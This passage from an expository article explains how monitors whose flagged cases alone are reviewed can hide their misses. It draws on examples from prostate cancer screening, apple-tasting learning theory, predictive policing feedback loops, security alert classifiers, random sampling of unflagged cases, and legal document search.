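They then ran a simulation to see how this affects the AUC, which measures how well a test's scores separate patients with and without the disease. They generated 5,000 patients, about 10% of them with the disease, and fixed the true AUC at 0.750. A simulated doctor verified about 10% of the patients, favouring those with high scores. Verification depended only on the score, so the correction's assumption held exactly. They drew five such samples from the same patients. The number of false negatives (here, verified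 patients with the disease who scored below the median) ranged from 0 to 4. The corrected AUC ranged from 0.550, which would indicate a nearly worthless test, to 0.852, which would indicate a good one.

The AUC did not consistently fall as the number of false negatives rose. The sample with the highest AUC had four false negatives and the one with the lowest had two, while another sample with two had an AUC of 0.690. This is probably because a false negative's effect on the AUC depends on the patient's score. A patient in the lowest tenth of scores had a 0.6% chance of being verified, so one diseased patient found in that group represents about 170 people.

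Over 2,000 repetitions, the corrected AUC averaged 0.758, so the method had little bias. But the middle 95% of the estimates ran from 0.577 to 0.860, compared with 0.728 to 0.774 when every patient was verified. Cronin and Vickers calculate that the study of 5,000 patients was no more precise than a fully verified study of about 100.

Verifying more patients helps only if it uncovers more misses. When the simulated doctor verified 60% of patients but almost none with low scores, the middle 95% of estimates ran from 0.552 to 0.819. Verifying 10% of patients, spread much more evenly across the scores, gave a narrower range, from 0.677 to 0.820. This is a reason for an organisation with a monitor to move some review effort from flagged to unflagged cases.

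Published studies have the same weakness. In one study of a self-administered swab test for cervical cancer, 122 of 435 women had the definitive examination. The researchers found no false negatives and reported a corrected recall of 100%, but Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single false negative would have lowered it to 70%. The estimate was more stable in a study of heart scans, which found 32 false negatives among 14,273 patients and reported a recall of 65%. Recall would have been 68% with 25 false negatives and 62% with 40. But fewer than 2% of the patients with negative scans were verified, so the estimate still depends on how doctors chose which patients to verify.

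Confidence intervals do not fully solve the problem. Researchers often calculate them by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of new samples from the original data and recording how much the estimate varies. If the original data contain no misses, the new samples can't contain any either, so every one gives a recall of 100%. In the simulation with 10% verification, the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true AUC only 77% of the time.

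### Missed prostate cancers

Prostate tumours produce large amounts of a protein called prostate-specific antigen (PSA), which a blood test can measure. One group of researchers used a correction to estimate how many cancers this test missed, and another looked for the missed cancers directly. For years, doctors generally recommended a biopsy only if a man's PSA was above about 4 nanograms per millilitre or if they felt something suspicious during a rectal examination. Men with lower readings rarely had a biopsy, so the test appeared to miss almost nothing.

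*Lowdown on PSA levels* (Karr, 2003) describes a 2003 study in which Punglia and colleagues tried to correct for this bias. They used data on 6,691 men from a screening programme in St. Louis, of whom 705 (11%) had a biopsy because their PSA exceeded 2.6 or their rectal examination was suspicious. They used the biopsy results to build a model that predicted cancer from PSA, age, race, family history and the examination result, then applied it to estimate how many cancers biopsies would have found in the other men. They concluded that the usual PSA threshold of 4.1 missed 82% of cancers in men under 60 and 65% in older men, which means recalls of 18% and 35%.

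According to PBS NewsHour's *PSA Tests Miss Over Half of All Prostate Cancers, Study Says* (2003), lowering the threshold to 2.6 would double recall in the younger men to 36%, but would also raise the share of healthy men who had an unnecessary biopsy from 2% to 6%. Punglia and colleagues acknowledged that doctors might have chosen men for biopsy using information not in the model. The correction assumes that they did not, and it cannot test that assumption.

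The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial provided much more direct evidence. It enrolled 18,882 healthy men aged 55 or over, gave half of them a placebo, and after seven years recommended a biopsy to every man without a cancer diagnosis, whatever his PSA. In the placebo group, 2,950 of the men who had this biopsy had never had a PSA above 4.0 or an abnormal rectal examination. Doctors following the usual rules would not have looked for cancer in these men, but the biopsies found it in 449 of them, or 15.2%. The rate rose steadily with PSA, from 6.6% among men with readings of 0.5 or less to 26.9% among those with readings between 3.1 and 4.0.

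*Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* (Ankerst, Chi and colleagues) calculated recall from the placebo group. Of 8,575 men, 5,587 had at least one biopsy, and 1,225 of those had cancer. A PSA threshold of 4.1 caught 20.5% of the cancers, with a specificity of 93.8%. A threshold of 1.1 caught 83.4%, but specificity fell to 38.9%, so most men without cancer would have had a false alarm.

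These results support Punglia and colleagues' main conclusion that the usual threshold missed most cancers, but not the corrected AUC of 0.86 they reported for men under 60. Ankerst and colleagues found an AUC of 0.678 overall and 0.699 for men under 70. The two groups of men differed, and the Prevention Trial had admitted only men who started with a PSA of 3.0 or less, which would lower both recall and AUC. But Cronin and Vickers found another likely cause of the difference in AUC. In the St. Louis data, the corrected recall stayed at 100% for every threshold below 0.9, which implies that no biopsy had found cancer in a man under 60 with a PSA below 0.9. There were about 2,300 such men. If a biopsy had found one cancer among them, the corrected recall at that threshold would have fallen to about 80% and the AUC to 0.78. From the Prevention Trial's results, Cronin and Vickers estimate that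 well over 100 of these men had cancer.

A high number of misses does not by itself show that doctors should lower the threshold, because many prostate cancers grow so slowly that they never cause harm. Zepf, in *Tips from Other Journals*, relays a caution that a rate of 15% is unsurprising given how often autopsies find prostate cancer, and that cancers in men with low PSA are less likely to be clinically significant. In the trial, 67 of the 449 cancers were high-grade, meaning they had a Gleason score of 7 or more. The score measures how abnormal the tumour looks under the microscope. PSA was also better at detecting high-grade cancers than prostate cancer overall, with an AUC of 0.782 for a score of at least 7 and 0.827 for at least 8. A test's recall therefore depends on whether every cancer counts as a violation or only the dangerous ones.

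### Comparing two tests without verified negatives

Researchers can learn which of two tests has the higher recall without verifying anyone who is negative on both. They give both tests to everyone and verify every patient who is positive on at least one. *Comparing dichotomous screening tests* (Chock, Irwig and colleagues, 1997) analyses this design. As with two versions of a monitor, it gives the ratio of the two recalls, because the unknown number of patients with the disease cancels out. The number of healthy patients cancels in the same way, so researchers can also compare the two false-alarm rates. The design cannot give an unbiased estimate of either test's own recall.

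*Comparison of Digital Rectal Examination and Serum Prostate Specific Antigen* (Catalona, Richie and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of this kind with 6,630 men. Each man had a PSA test and a rectal examination, and doctors performed a biopsy if PSA was above 4 or the examination was suspicious. The biopsies found 264 cancers. PSA had flagged 216 of them and the examination 146, so the recall of PSA was 1.48 times that of the examination. Both tests had flagged 98 of the cancers, PSA alone 118, and the examination alone 48.

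The figure of 216 out of 264, or 82%, overstates the recall of PSA because it leaves out every cancer that both tests missed. About 4,900 of the men were negative on both. If 15% of them had cancer, as in the Prevention Trial, there would be about 740 more cancers. Recall would then be about 22% for PSA and 15% for the examination, but the ratio between them would still be 1.48.

The ratio is reliable only if doctors verify the two tests' positive results equally often. Of roughly 1,720 men with a suspicious result, only 1,167 had a biopsy. The reported precision figures, 32% for PSA and 21% for the examination, imply that about 68% of the men with a high PSA and 70% of those with a suspicious examination had a biopsy, so unequal verification probably did not distort the ratio much.

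In the same data, using the examination as well as PSA led to about 490 more biopsies and found 48 more cancers. About 440 of those biopsies found no cancer, which is about nine unnecessary biopsies for each extra cancer found. This ratio can be calculated without knowing how many cancers both tests missed. An organisation with two monitors can likewise use its reviewed flags to calculate how many extra false alarms the second monitor raises for each extra case it catches.

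Comparisons of whole AUCs are less reliable, because the AUC depends on how the tests rank patients who score below the thresholds, and few of these patients have the definitive test. In many trials, researchers verify disease status only in patients with suspicious scores or later symptoms and treat most of the others as healthy. According to *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests*, the resulting error can lead them to choose the worse of two tests.

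## What happens when a monitor is tuned on the cases it flags

Organisations use reviewed flags both to measure a monitor and to adjust it by raising its threshold or retraining it. The adjusted monitor then determines which cases reviewers see, so an error caused by missing labels can grow from one round to the next.

### Raising the threshold

In world A, the monitor flags 2,000 actions, catches 800 violations and misses 200. Suppose the reviewers complain about false alarms, and the organisation finds that only 100 of the 900 lowest-scoring flagged actions were violations. It raises the threshold so that the monitor no longer flags actions with scores that low.

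| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| Confirmed violations | 800 | 700 |
| False alarms | 1,200 | 400 |
| Precision | 40% | 64% |
| Misses | 200 | 300 |
| Recall | 80% | 70% |

Two-thirds of the false alarms have gone, and the dashboard shows a large rise in precision. When it makes the change, the organisation can also calculate the proportional fall in recall. The new threshold would have caught 700 of the 800 known violations, so recall falls by an eighth, whatever it was before. In world B, it would fall from 10% to 8.75%.

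This knowledge soon goes out of date, because reviewers no longer see actions of the dropped kind. If violations among those actions later rose from 100 to 1,000, the monitor would still flag 1,100 actions and the reviewers would still confirm 700. Precision would stay at 64%, but recall would fall to 700 out of 1,900, or 37%.

Tuning on flags also tends to move the threshold towards flagging less. Reviewers see only flagged actions, so they can discover that a flagged group contains few violations but not that an unflagged group contains many. One unlucky month can therefore have a permanent effect. Suppose the monitor flags 20 actions of a certain kind each month, each with a 20% chance of being a violation, and the organisation stops flagging any kind with a monthly precision below 10%. In any month, there is a 7% chance that reviewers find no more than one violation among the 20. The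 chance of this happening at least once in a year is 58%. After that, the monitor no longer flags actions of this kind, so later reviews can't correct the mistake.

### Retraining on flagged cases

Many monitors are models that learn from labelled examples. If the organisation retrains its model on the reviewed flags, the new training data contain 800 violations and 1,200 false alarms. The model may get better at telling these apart, which would raise precision. But if most of the misses in world B are of a type that the monitor never flags, the data contain no examples of that type, and reviewing more flags from the same monitor would not add any.

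Some organisations might add the unflagged actions to the training data and label them harmless. In world B, the data would contain 7,200 violations labelled harmless, nine times as many as were labelled correctly. A model that fitted these labels well would learn to let such violations pass.

Retraining can also make the effects of raising a threshold hard to reverse. Once the monitor stops flagging a kind of action, new examples of it stop entering the training data. If the organisation trains only on data from recent months, the old examples eventually drop out too. Lowering the threshold again may not bring back the lost detections, because the retrained model may give those actions much lower scores.

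### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) formalized this problem in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. In their setup, a learner (a program that improves with experience) receives cases one at a time, predicts 1 or 0 for each, and gets the true label only when it predicts 1. The name comes from sorting apples by taste, where the sorter finds out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. Biting into a rotten apple and throwing away a good one both count as mistakes.

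For a monitor, predicting 1 means raising a flag, and the good apples are the violations. The learner gets feedback on its false alarms but not on its misses.

An example from Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, shows why such a learner must sometimes flag cases that look harmless. Suppose there are infinitely many kinds of action and exactly one is a violation. The best guess for any new kind is that it is harmless. A learner that got every label could follow this guess and make only one mistake, when the harmful kind first appeared. With apple-tasting feedback, a learner that followed the same guess would flag nothing, learn nothing, and miss the harmful kind every time. If all kinds but one were violations, the problem would be easy, because the learner could flag everything until it found the harmless kind.

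Flagging at random is one way out. Take an ordinary learner that would make at most *M*₊ false alarms and *M*₋ misses if it got every label. Flag every case that it would flag, and flag each of the others with probability *p*. Over *T* cases, the random flags cause at most about *pT* extra false alarms. The learner now discovers a miss only when a random flag lands on one, which takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so there are at most about *M*₋/*p* misses. The expected number of mistakes is then at most

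*M*₊ + *pT* + *M*₋/*p*

This is smallest when *p* = √(*M*₋/*T*), which gives *M*₊ + 2√(*T* *M*₋). Helmbold and colleagues proved this bound for their general method of converting an ordinary learner into an apple-tasting one.

Suppose an ordinary learner would need four misses to learn the right rule, and the monitor sees 1,000,000 actions. The best *p* is 0.2%, which means about 2,000 extra flags and up to 2,000 misses. With 100,000,000 actions, the best *p* falls to 0.02% and both numbers rise to 20,000. Mistakes grow tenfold while the number of actions grows a hundredfold, so a smaller share of actions leads to mistakes.

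The bound treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is *c* times as bad, the same calculation gives *p* = √(*cM*₋/*T*). With *c* = 100 and a million actions, the monitor should flag 2% of the harmless-looking actions, or about 20,000, which is ten times the total number of flags in the running example.

Raman and colleagues worked out how the number of mistakes must grow with *T* when the learner uses the best possible strategy against the worst possible sequence of cases. They assumed that one rule in a known set of candidate rules labels every case correctly. There are only three possibilities:

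- Θ(1): the number of mistakes stays below a fixed limit, however many cases arrive.
- Θ(√*T*): mistakes grow in proportion to the square root of the number of cases.
- Θ(*T*): mistakes remain a fixed share of all cases, so the learner never really learns.

The first rate applies to any finite list of rules. The learner can flag every case that at least one remaining rule counts as a violation. Each false alarm then eliminates at least one rule, so with 1,000 rules there are at most 999 false alarms and no misses. The problem in which one of infinitely many kinds is harmful falls under the second, square-root rate. If a learner gets every label, only the first and third rates are possible, so the square-root rate results from one-sided feedback.

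The rate depends on a number that Raman and colleagues call the effective width, *w*. Roughly, *w* is the number of violations an adversary must reveal before it runs out of harmless cases that the learner cannot safely ignore. The number of mistakes stays bounded if *w* is 1, grows in proportion to √((*w* − 1)*T*) if *w* is larger but finite, and grows in proportion to *T* if *w* is infinite.

Random flagging may be awkward for an organisation that has to explain why it investigated someone. Chase and Mehalel (2025) showed in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* that a learner can do without it. Their deterministic learner, which always makes the same decisions on the same sequence of cases, makes at most on the order of √(*L* *T* log *T*) mistakes. *L* is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when it gets every label. The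 bound for a randomised learner is on the order of √(*LT*), so avoiding randomness raises the bound by a factor of √(log *T*), which grows very slowly.

The penalty can be much larger when no rule is perfect. Chase and Mehalel found that for hard problems, if the best rule makes *k* mistakes over *T* cases, a randomised learner makes about *k* + √*T* mistakes and a deterministic one about √(*kT*), ignoring constants and logarithms. With a million cases and a best rule that gets 100 wrong, these formulas give about 1,100 mistakes for the randomised learner and 10,000 for the deterministic one.

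A team with a backlog can also choose the order in which it checks cases. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, found that this adds a fourth possible rate, at which mistakes keep growing but no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases. Choosing the order does not help much when one harmful kind is hidden among infinitely many harmless ones, because mistakes still grow roughly as the square root of the number of cases.

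These are worst-case results, and real cases may be easier. Sculley's *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) tested several methods on problems such as spam filtering, where users never open messages that the filter has marked as spam. The filter gets feedback only on the messages it delivers, so its hidden errors are legitimate messages in the spam folder. One-sided feedback could severely impair the Perceptron, a simple classifier that adjusts only after a mistake. A monitor's only visible mistakes would be false alarms, so every correction would make a Perceptron flag less.

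Sculley found that the apple-tasting conversion could request more labels than necessary. Classifiers that also learn from correct predictions near the threshold could do significantly better without any modification, probably because correct flags there push the classifier towards flagging similar cases, which offsets the effect of the false alarms. Such a classifier still gets no labels for violations that score far below the threshold.

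### Predictive policing

Police forces can create the same loop, but with areas of a city instead of individual actions. Officers discover crimes where they patrol, so a forecast based on their records sends them back to those areas.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied this with police records from Oakland, California. To measure drug crime independently of where police had looked, they combined a national survey of drug use with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was fairly even across Oakland. But drug arrests were concentrated in two mostly non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the areas outside them.

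They then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime-forecasting software, on the city's drug crime records. The algorithm is adapted from models of earthquake aftershocks, so each recorded crime temporarily raises the forecast for its location. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups.

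To test for feedback, Lum and Isaac simulated extra patrols, assumed they would find 20% more crime in the targeted areas, and added those crimes to the data for later forecasts. The predicted gap between targeted and other areas was larger than in a run without the extra crimes. This shows how the algorithm would respond to such an increase, but not whether real patrols would find that much more crime.

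Critics objected that the survey estimate shows where drug users live, which may not be where they use drugs. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) replied that most drug use happens indoors, often at home. It added that the feedback argument does not depend on this estimate, because targeted patrols would make even representative records unrepresentative. PredPol replied in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it does not forecast drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively.

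*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop as an urn containing red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the only police officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The share of red balls is the chance that the officer will visit area A.

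If both areas have the same crime rate, the officer should divide the days equally. But the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting numbers. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 609 red and 379 black balls, the share will probably stay within a few points of 62%, so the old records determine the result and new patrols never correct them.

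In Ensign and colleagues' model of predictive policing, if two areas have different crime rates, the one with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. With a 10% rate in area A and an 11% rate in area B, B should get about 52% of patrols, but its share tends to 100%. The number of crimes recorded in B depends on both its crime rate and how often the officer goes there, so B's advantage compounds.

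With rates this close, however, the process is very slow. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour and we ignore chance, area B would have only about two-thirds of the balls when area A has 1,000. Area B's share would reach 90% only after the urn held billions of balls. For areas with similar crime rates, early luck and old records therefore matter more in practice than the eventual limit.

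The effect was much faster in a simulation based on Oakland, where the differences were larger and old records gradually disappeared. Ensign and colleagues compared the area with the most recorded drug crime to the area with the second most, and then to a randomly chosen area. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols in one comparison and 61.0% in the other, but its share went to 100% in both.

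Crimes that residents report can limit the loop, because they enter the records even when no officer is in the area. When reported and discovered crimes had equal weight in the simulation, the shares were closer to the right values but still wrong. For the same Oakland figures, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives long-run shares of about 60% and 66%, so the errors are only three to five percentage points. But this assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere, which they may not. Also, drug use, unlike car theft, often has no victim to report it.

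Ensign and colleagues corrected the loop by adjusting for the chance that police would visit each area. Suppose an officer spends 90 days in area A and 10 in area B, and finds a crime on half the days in each.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Days visited | 90 | 10 |
| Crimes found | 45 | 5 |
| Share of records to drop | 90% | 10% |
| Records left, on average | 4.5 | 4.5 |

After the correction, the recorded crime rates are equal. An analyst could also keep all the records and divide each count by the chance of a visit, which gives 45 / 0.9 = 50 and 5 / 0.1 = 50. Manapat proposed the same weighting for card payments, and statisticians call it the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. In the Oakland simulation, the corrected urn settled near the right shares. When Ensign and colleagues filtered the data for PredPol's algorithm in the same way, its forecasts were still noisy but varied around the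 right shares.

Like any such weighting, the correction works only if officers have some chance of visiting every area. It also assumes that they find crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they search people more aggressively in one area, they will find more of the crime there, and adjusting for the number of visits will not correct for that.

### Adapting a security monitor

Researchers can measure how tuning affects missed cases by hiding most of the labels in a fully labeled dataset from the monitor. Ndichu and Ozawa (2026) did this with computer security alerts in *STRAL*. Their STRAL system updates a classifier that decides which alerts human analysts should see. When the scores of incoming alerts change noticeably, the system requests labels for some recent alerts and trains the classifier further on them. Half of the labels go to the alerts with the highest scores and half to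 those closest to the threshold, which stays fixed.

The researchers compared STRAL with a frozen copy of the original classifier. They counted the important alerts that only the frozen copy caught (lost detections) and those that only STRAL caught (gained detections). A version called Guard tested each proposed update on earlier labelled alerts and rejected it if recall fell or false alarms rose.

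The differences were largest on NAD-CD, a set of about 845,000 network alerts, of which 16,077 were important. Precision in the table is calculated from the published recall and false-alarm figures.

| How alerts were chosen for labelling | Labels | Lost | Gained | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 0 | – | – | 36% | 81% |
| Half highest scores, half near threshold (STRAL) | 2,000 | 2,328 | 3,000 | 40% | 65% |
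| Highest scores only | 2,000 | 1,224 | 3,511 | 50% | 67% |
| Near threshold only | 2,000 | 2,333 | 3,045 | 41% | 67% |
| Uncertain cases, with a variable cut-off | 2,000 | 2,145 | 1,222 | 30% | 69% |
| Random, when scores changed | 2,000 | 1,011 | 6,497 | 70% | 57% |
| Random, at regular intervals | 2,000 | 835 | 2,217 | 45% | 70% |
| As STRAL, with Guard | 3,550 | 0 | 0 | 36% | 81% |

Among the methods that changed the classifier, the two random ones lost the fewest earlier detections. One of them nearly doubled recall but had the lowest precision, and its false alarms rose from 1,400 to about 8,400. An organisation that judged these methods by precision would have preferred the frozen classifier, which missed almost two-thirds of the important alerts.

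Labelling only the highest-scoring cases is the closest of these methods to reviewing only flagged cases. It raised recall to 50%, so such labels can be useful, but the updated classifier missed about a fifth of what the original had detected. The methods requested labels at different times, so the comparison between them is only rough. On a second dataset, Wazuh, where the frozen classifier already caught 99% of attacks, random labelling after score changes gained one detection and almost quadrupled false alarms.

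Overall recall can also rise while recall on familiar cases falls. Each NAD-CD alert carries an identifier for the detection rule that produced it. STRAL's recall rose from 18% to 32% on alerts whose identifiers were absent from the original training data, but fell from 52% to 47% on the rest.

When Ndichu and Ozawa removed the identifiers and repeated the experiment, the result resembled the effect of raising the threshold in the running example. STRAL's false alarms fell from about 860 to 230 and precision rose from 65% to 78%, but recall fell from 10% to 5%. An analyst who saw only the flagged alerts would have concluded that the update helped.

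Guard prevented losses on the main NAD-CD sample by rejecting all 71 proposed updates, so the organisation would have used 3,550 labels without changing its classifier. On the full dataset of 8.45 million alerts, it accepted one of 511 updates. That update gained 1,935 detections and lost none, but testing all 511 took 25,550 labels, or about 13 for each detection gained. Guard also doesn't guarantee that an accepted update will lose no detections. On Wazuh, it reduced false alarms from 522 to 471 but lost two detections, because alerts that arrive after an update can differ from the ones used to test it.

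These experiments supplied correct labels immediately, which human analysts cannot do. The "important" alerts in NAD-CD were also not necessarily confirmed attacks. The exact gains and losses may therefore differ for a working security team.

### When tuning on flags is reasonable

An organisation can have good reasons to tune its monitor on flags. Reviewers have limited time, and if the monitor is a guard, each false alarm blocks someone's legitimate action. In the running example, reviewers checked nine actions for every violation they found among the 900 lowest-scoring flags. If catching one violation is not worth nine reviews, raising the threshold is the right decision. This is true in both world A and world B, because the decision depends on the violations among the dropped flags, not on how many the monitor was already missing.

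The decision remains right only if about one in nine cases in the dropped group is still a violation. This is plausible when violations have stable causes, such as a faulty machine that produces the same defect each month. Ndichu and Ozawa's results on two small sets of alerts from a system called AMiner also support a limited form of tuning. STRAL reduced false alarms from 14 to 11 on one set, using 72 labels, and from 6 to 5 on the other, using 64, without losing any detections on either. The frozen classifier already caught more than 95% of the attacks in both sets, so there were few unfamiliar violations for it to miss.

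The argument is much weaker when people can adapt to the monitor. A fraudster who finds that small payments no longer raise alarms has a reason to make more of them, so raising the threshold can increase the number of violations below it. The argument is also weak when the monitor has never had good recall, since tuning on flags cannot reveal the types of violation it has always missed.

An organisation can raise the threshold and still review a small random share of the dropped flags. With a 5% share, reviewers would check about 45 of the 900 actions and expect to find five violations. If violations of that kind rose from 100 to 1,000, reviewers would find about 50.

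## Checking a random sample of the unflagged cases

Reviewing a random share of dropped flags reveals only the kinds of violation that the monitor used to catch. To estimate all of its misses, an organisation has to sample from everything the monitor let pass. If reviewers check *n* of the *N* unflagged cases and find *k* violations, then

estimated *M* = *N* × *k* / *n*

and recall is *C* / (*C* + *M*), as before.

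In the running example, *N* is 998,000. A sample of 1,000 from world B should contain about seven misses. Finding seven would give estimates of about 6,990 total misses and 10.3% recall, close to the true recall of 10%. A sample of 1,000 from world A should contain 0.2 misses on average, so about 82% of such samples would contain none.

### Why random selection works

The organisation picks the cases at random, so a missed violation is as likely to be selected as a harmless action, regardless of its type or the score the monitor gave it. On average, the share of violations in the sample therefore equals the share among all unflagged cases. This holds regardless of why the monitor missed them, whether its scores are calibrated, or whether the misses came steadily or in one burst. A large enough sample brings the estimate as close to the true recall as needed, so recall is identified.

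For a random sample to give a sound estimate, the list of unflagged cases must be complete, because an action that was never logged cannot be sampled. Reviewers must also reach a verdict on every case drawn. If they skip files they cannot open, the estimate covers only the files they could open. They must also be able to recognise a violation, since their errors carry over into the estimate.

### When the sample contains no misses

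An organisation that finds no misses in 1,000 cases cannot conclude that there are none. If a share *p* of the unflagged cases are violations, the chance that *n* random cases contain no violation is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

If a fraction *p* of the unflagged cases are misses, the chance that reviewers find none in a random sample of *n* falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. If they find none, the upper 95% limit on *p* is about 3/*n*, because with a larger *p* they would have found at least one miss more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

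If a sample of 1,000 contains no misses, the upper limit is 0.3% of the 998,000 unflagged cases, or about 2,990 misses, so recall could be as low as 21%. Because this is a limit rather than an estimate, actual recall may be far higher. Guidance on drug safety applies the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can paradoxically give an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has.

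To show a higher recall, reviewers must check more cases without finding a miss.

| Recall to be shown | Most misses allowed | Clean checks needed | Chance of a clean sample in world A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 2,990 | 1,000 | 82% |
| 50% | 800 | 3,740 | 47% |
| 70% | 343 | 8,730 | 17% |
| 80% | 200 | 14,970 | 5% |

The monitor in world A has a recall of 80%, yet more than half the time it would fail a test that required 3,740 checks without a miss. An organisation can allow for this by planning a larger sample in which one miss is acceptable. When reviewers find exactly one miss, the upper limit is about 4.7/*n*, so one miss in 5,920 checks also shows a recall of at least 50%. The organisation has to choose its plan before sampling, because repeated attempts make it more likely to pass by chance. If recall were exactly 50%, each new sample of 3,740 would have a 5% chance of containing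 no misses, and an organisation that kept drawing new samples would have about a 40% chance of getting such a sample within ten tries.

These numbers depend on the ratio of unflagged cases to caught violations, not on the volume of traffic. An organisation with a hundred times as many actions, flags and caught violations would still need about 3,740 clean checks to show a recall of 50%.

Getting a good estimate of the number of misses requires checking far more cases than setting a limit on it does. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated how many random cases it takes to estimate a rate to within 20% of its true value with 95% confidence. It takes 865 cases if the rate is 10%, 9,508 if it is 1%, and 95,941 if it is 0.1%. By the same formula, world B would take about 13,200 checks and world A about 324,000, or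 a third of all the unflagged actions.

World A's organisation probably doesn't need that much precision, because errors in the estimated number of misses have less effect on recall when recall is high. An error of 20% either way would put recall between 77% and 83%, and an error of 50% would put it between 73% and 89%. Keeping the error within 50% takes about 71,000 checks, which is still 35 times the number of flags the reviewers already handle.

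### Sampling by score

Reviewers find more misses per check if they concentrate on cases that the monitor almost flagged. The organisation can correct for the uneven selection with the weighting that Manapat proposed for blocked payments, where π is a case's chance of entering the sample:

estimated *M* = sum of 1/π over the misses found

Suppose 18,000 of the unflagged actions scored just below the threshold, and they include 160 of world A's 200 misses. Reviewers who check 1,000 of these actions at random should find about nine misses, each representing 18 misses in the group. The estimated total would typically be off by about 50 in either direction, which would put recall, counting only these misses, between about 79% and 88%. With a simple random sample of all the unflagged actions, reviewers would have to check about 44,000 to find nine misses.

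The other 980,000 actions contain the remaining 40 misses. If reviewers check 3,000 of these actions, they will probably find no misses, and the rule of three then gives an upper limit of 980 misses in this group. With the 160 misses near the threshold included, recall could be as low as 41%. The checks therefore give a good estimate of the misses near the threshold, but only a loose upper limit on the rest.

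The 3,000 checks of low-scoring actions are needed even though they found no misses. Suppose that world B has the same 160 misses near the threshold and 7,040 among the low-scoring actions. The near-threshold sample would look the same in both worlds and suggest a recall of 83%. Only the low-scoring sample would reveal the difference, because it should contain about 22 misses in world B.

Each group's share of the checks should be proportional to *Nσ*, where *N* is the group's size and *σ* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)) measures how much the verdicts vary within it. In world A, this formula assigns about 21% of the checks to the near-threshold group and 79% to the rest, so the split of 1,000 and 3,000 is nearly ideal. These 4,000 checks estimate the total number of misses about as precisely as 12,500 simple random ones would.

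Nobody knows *p* in advance, so Wei and colleagues suggest estimating it from a small pilot sample of each group. But a pilot sample of the low-scoring actions will usually contain no misses, and the formula, applied directly to that result, would assign no more checks to that group. To avoid this, they add one imaginary violation and one imaginary harmless case to each group's pilot results, so that every group gets some checks.

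Sampling in direct proportion to the score makes the problem worse. An action with a 1-in-100,000 chance of selection counts as 100,000 misses if it is sampled and turns out to be a violation. The estimate is correct on average over many samples, but most samples contain no such action and so give an estimate that is too low. The confidence interval is likely to be too narrow as well, because analysts calculate it from the same sample. Score-guided sampling is therefore least reliable for violations that the monitor scores low, which may be the ones the organisation most needs to know about.

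*AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) tested this sort of weighting on synthetic bank transfers with known labels. The sample kept all 1,251 illicit transfers and 2,502 of about a million legitimate ones, oversampling those that looked suspicious. A detector that flags everything had a precision of 33.3% on the unweighted sample. Weighting corrected this to 0.12%, its true precision on the full data. For two ordinary detectors, the typical error in F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, was at most 2.6 percentage points, compared with 4.4 to 7.4 points when the legitimate transfers were sampled uniformly. But the 95% intervals were 27 to 55 points wide. The recall figures were exact only because the sample included every illicit transfer, which an organisation with a live monitor cannot arrange.

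### Blair and Maron's test of a document search

Lawyers have checked for missed cases longer than most people who run monitors, because a party to a lawsuit may have to find every relevant document in a large archive. The search is the monitor, the documents it retrieves are the flagged cases, and the relevant documents it doesn't retrieve are the missed cases.

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested STAIRS, an IBM system that searched the full text of documents for chosen words. The archive held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, that a company needed to defend a large lawsuit. Two lawyers made 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into searches. The lawyers required at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request, and the paralegals revised each search until the lawyer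 who made the request stated in writing that it had reached this level.

Blair and Maron measured the results for 40 of the requests. Precision averaged 79%, but recall averaged 20%. For individual requests, recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. The lawyers were astonished, because they had seen only the retrieved documents, about four-fifths of which were relevant, and had no way of noticing the relevant ones the searches had missed.

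For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of the whole archive would have had to be very large. Blair and Maron instead sampled randomly from parts of the unretrieved archive that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they were not ordinary search results. The estimate omits any missed documents outside those parts, so the 20% recall figure is a maximum. Blair and Maron thought they might have found less than half of the missed documents, which would put recall below about 11%.

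Many of the missed documents used words that nobody had thought to search for. The lawyers wanted everything about a certain accident, but people involved in it, and perhaps to blame, tended to call it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. For another request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that led to relevant documents. A sample that favoured documents similar to the retrieved ones would probably have missed many of these documents.

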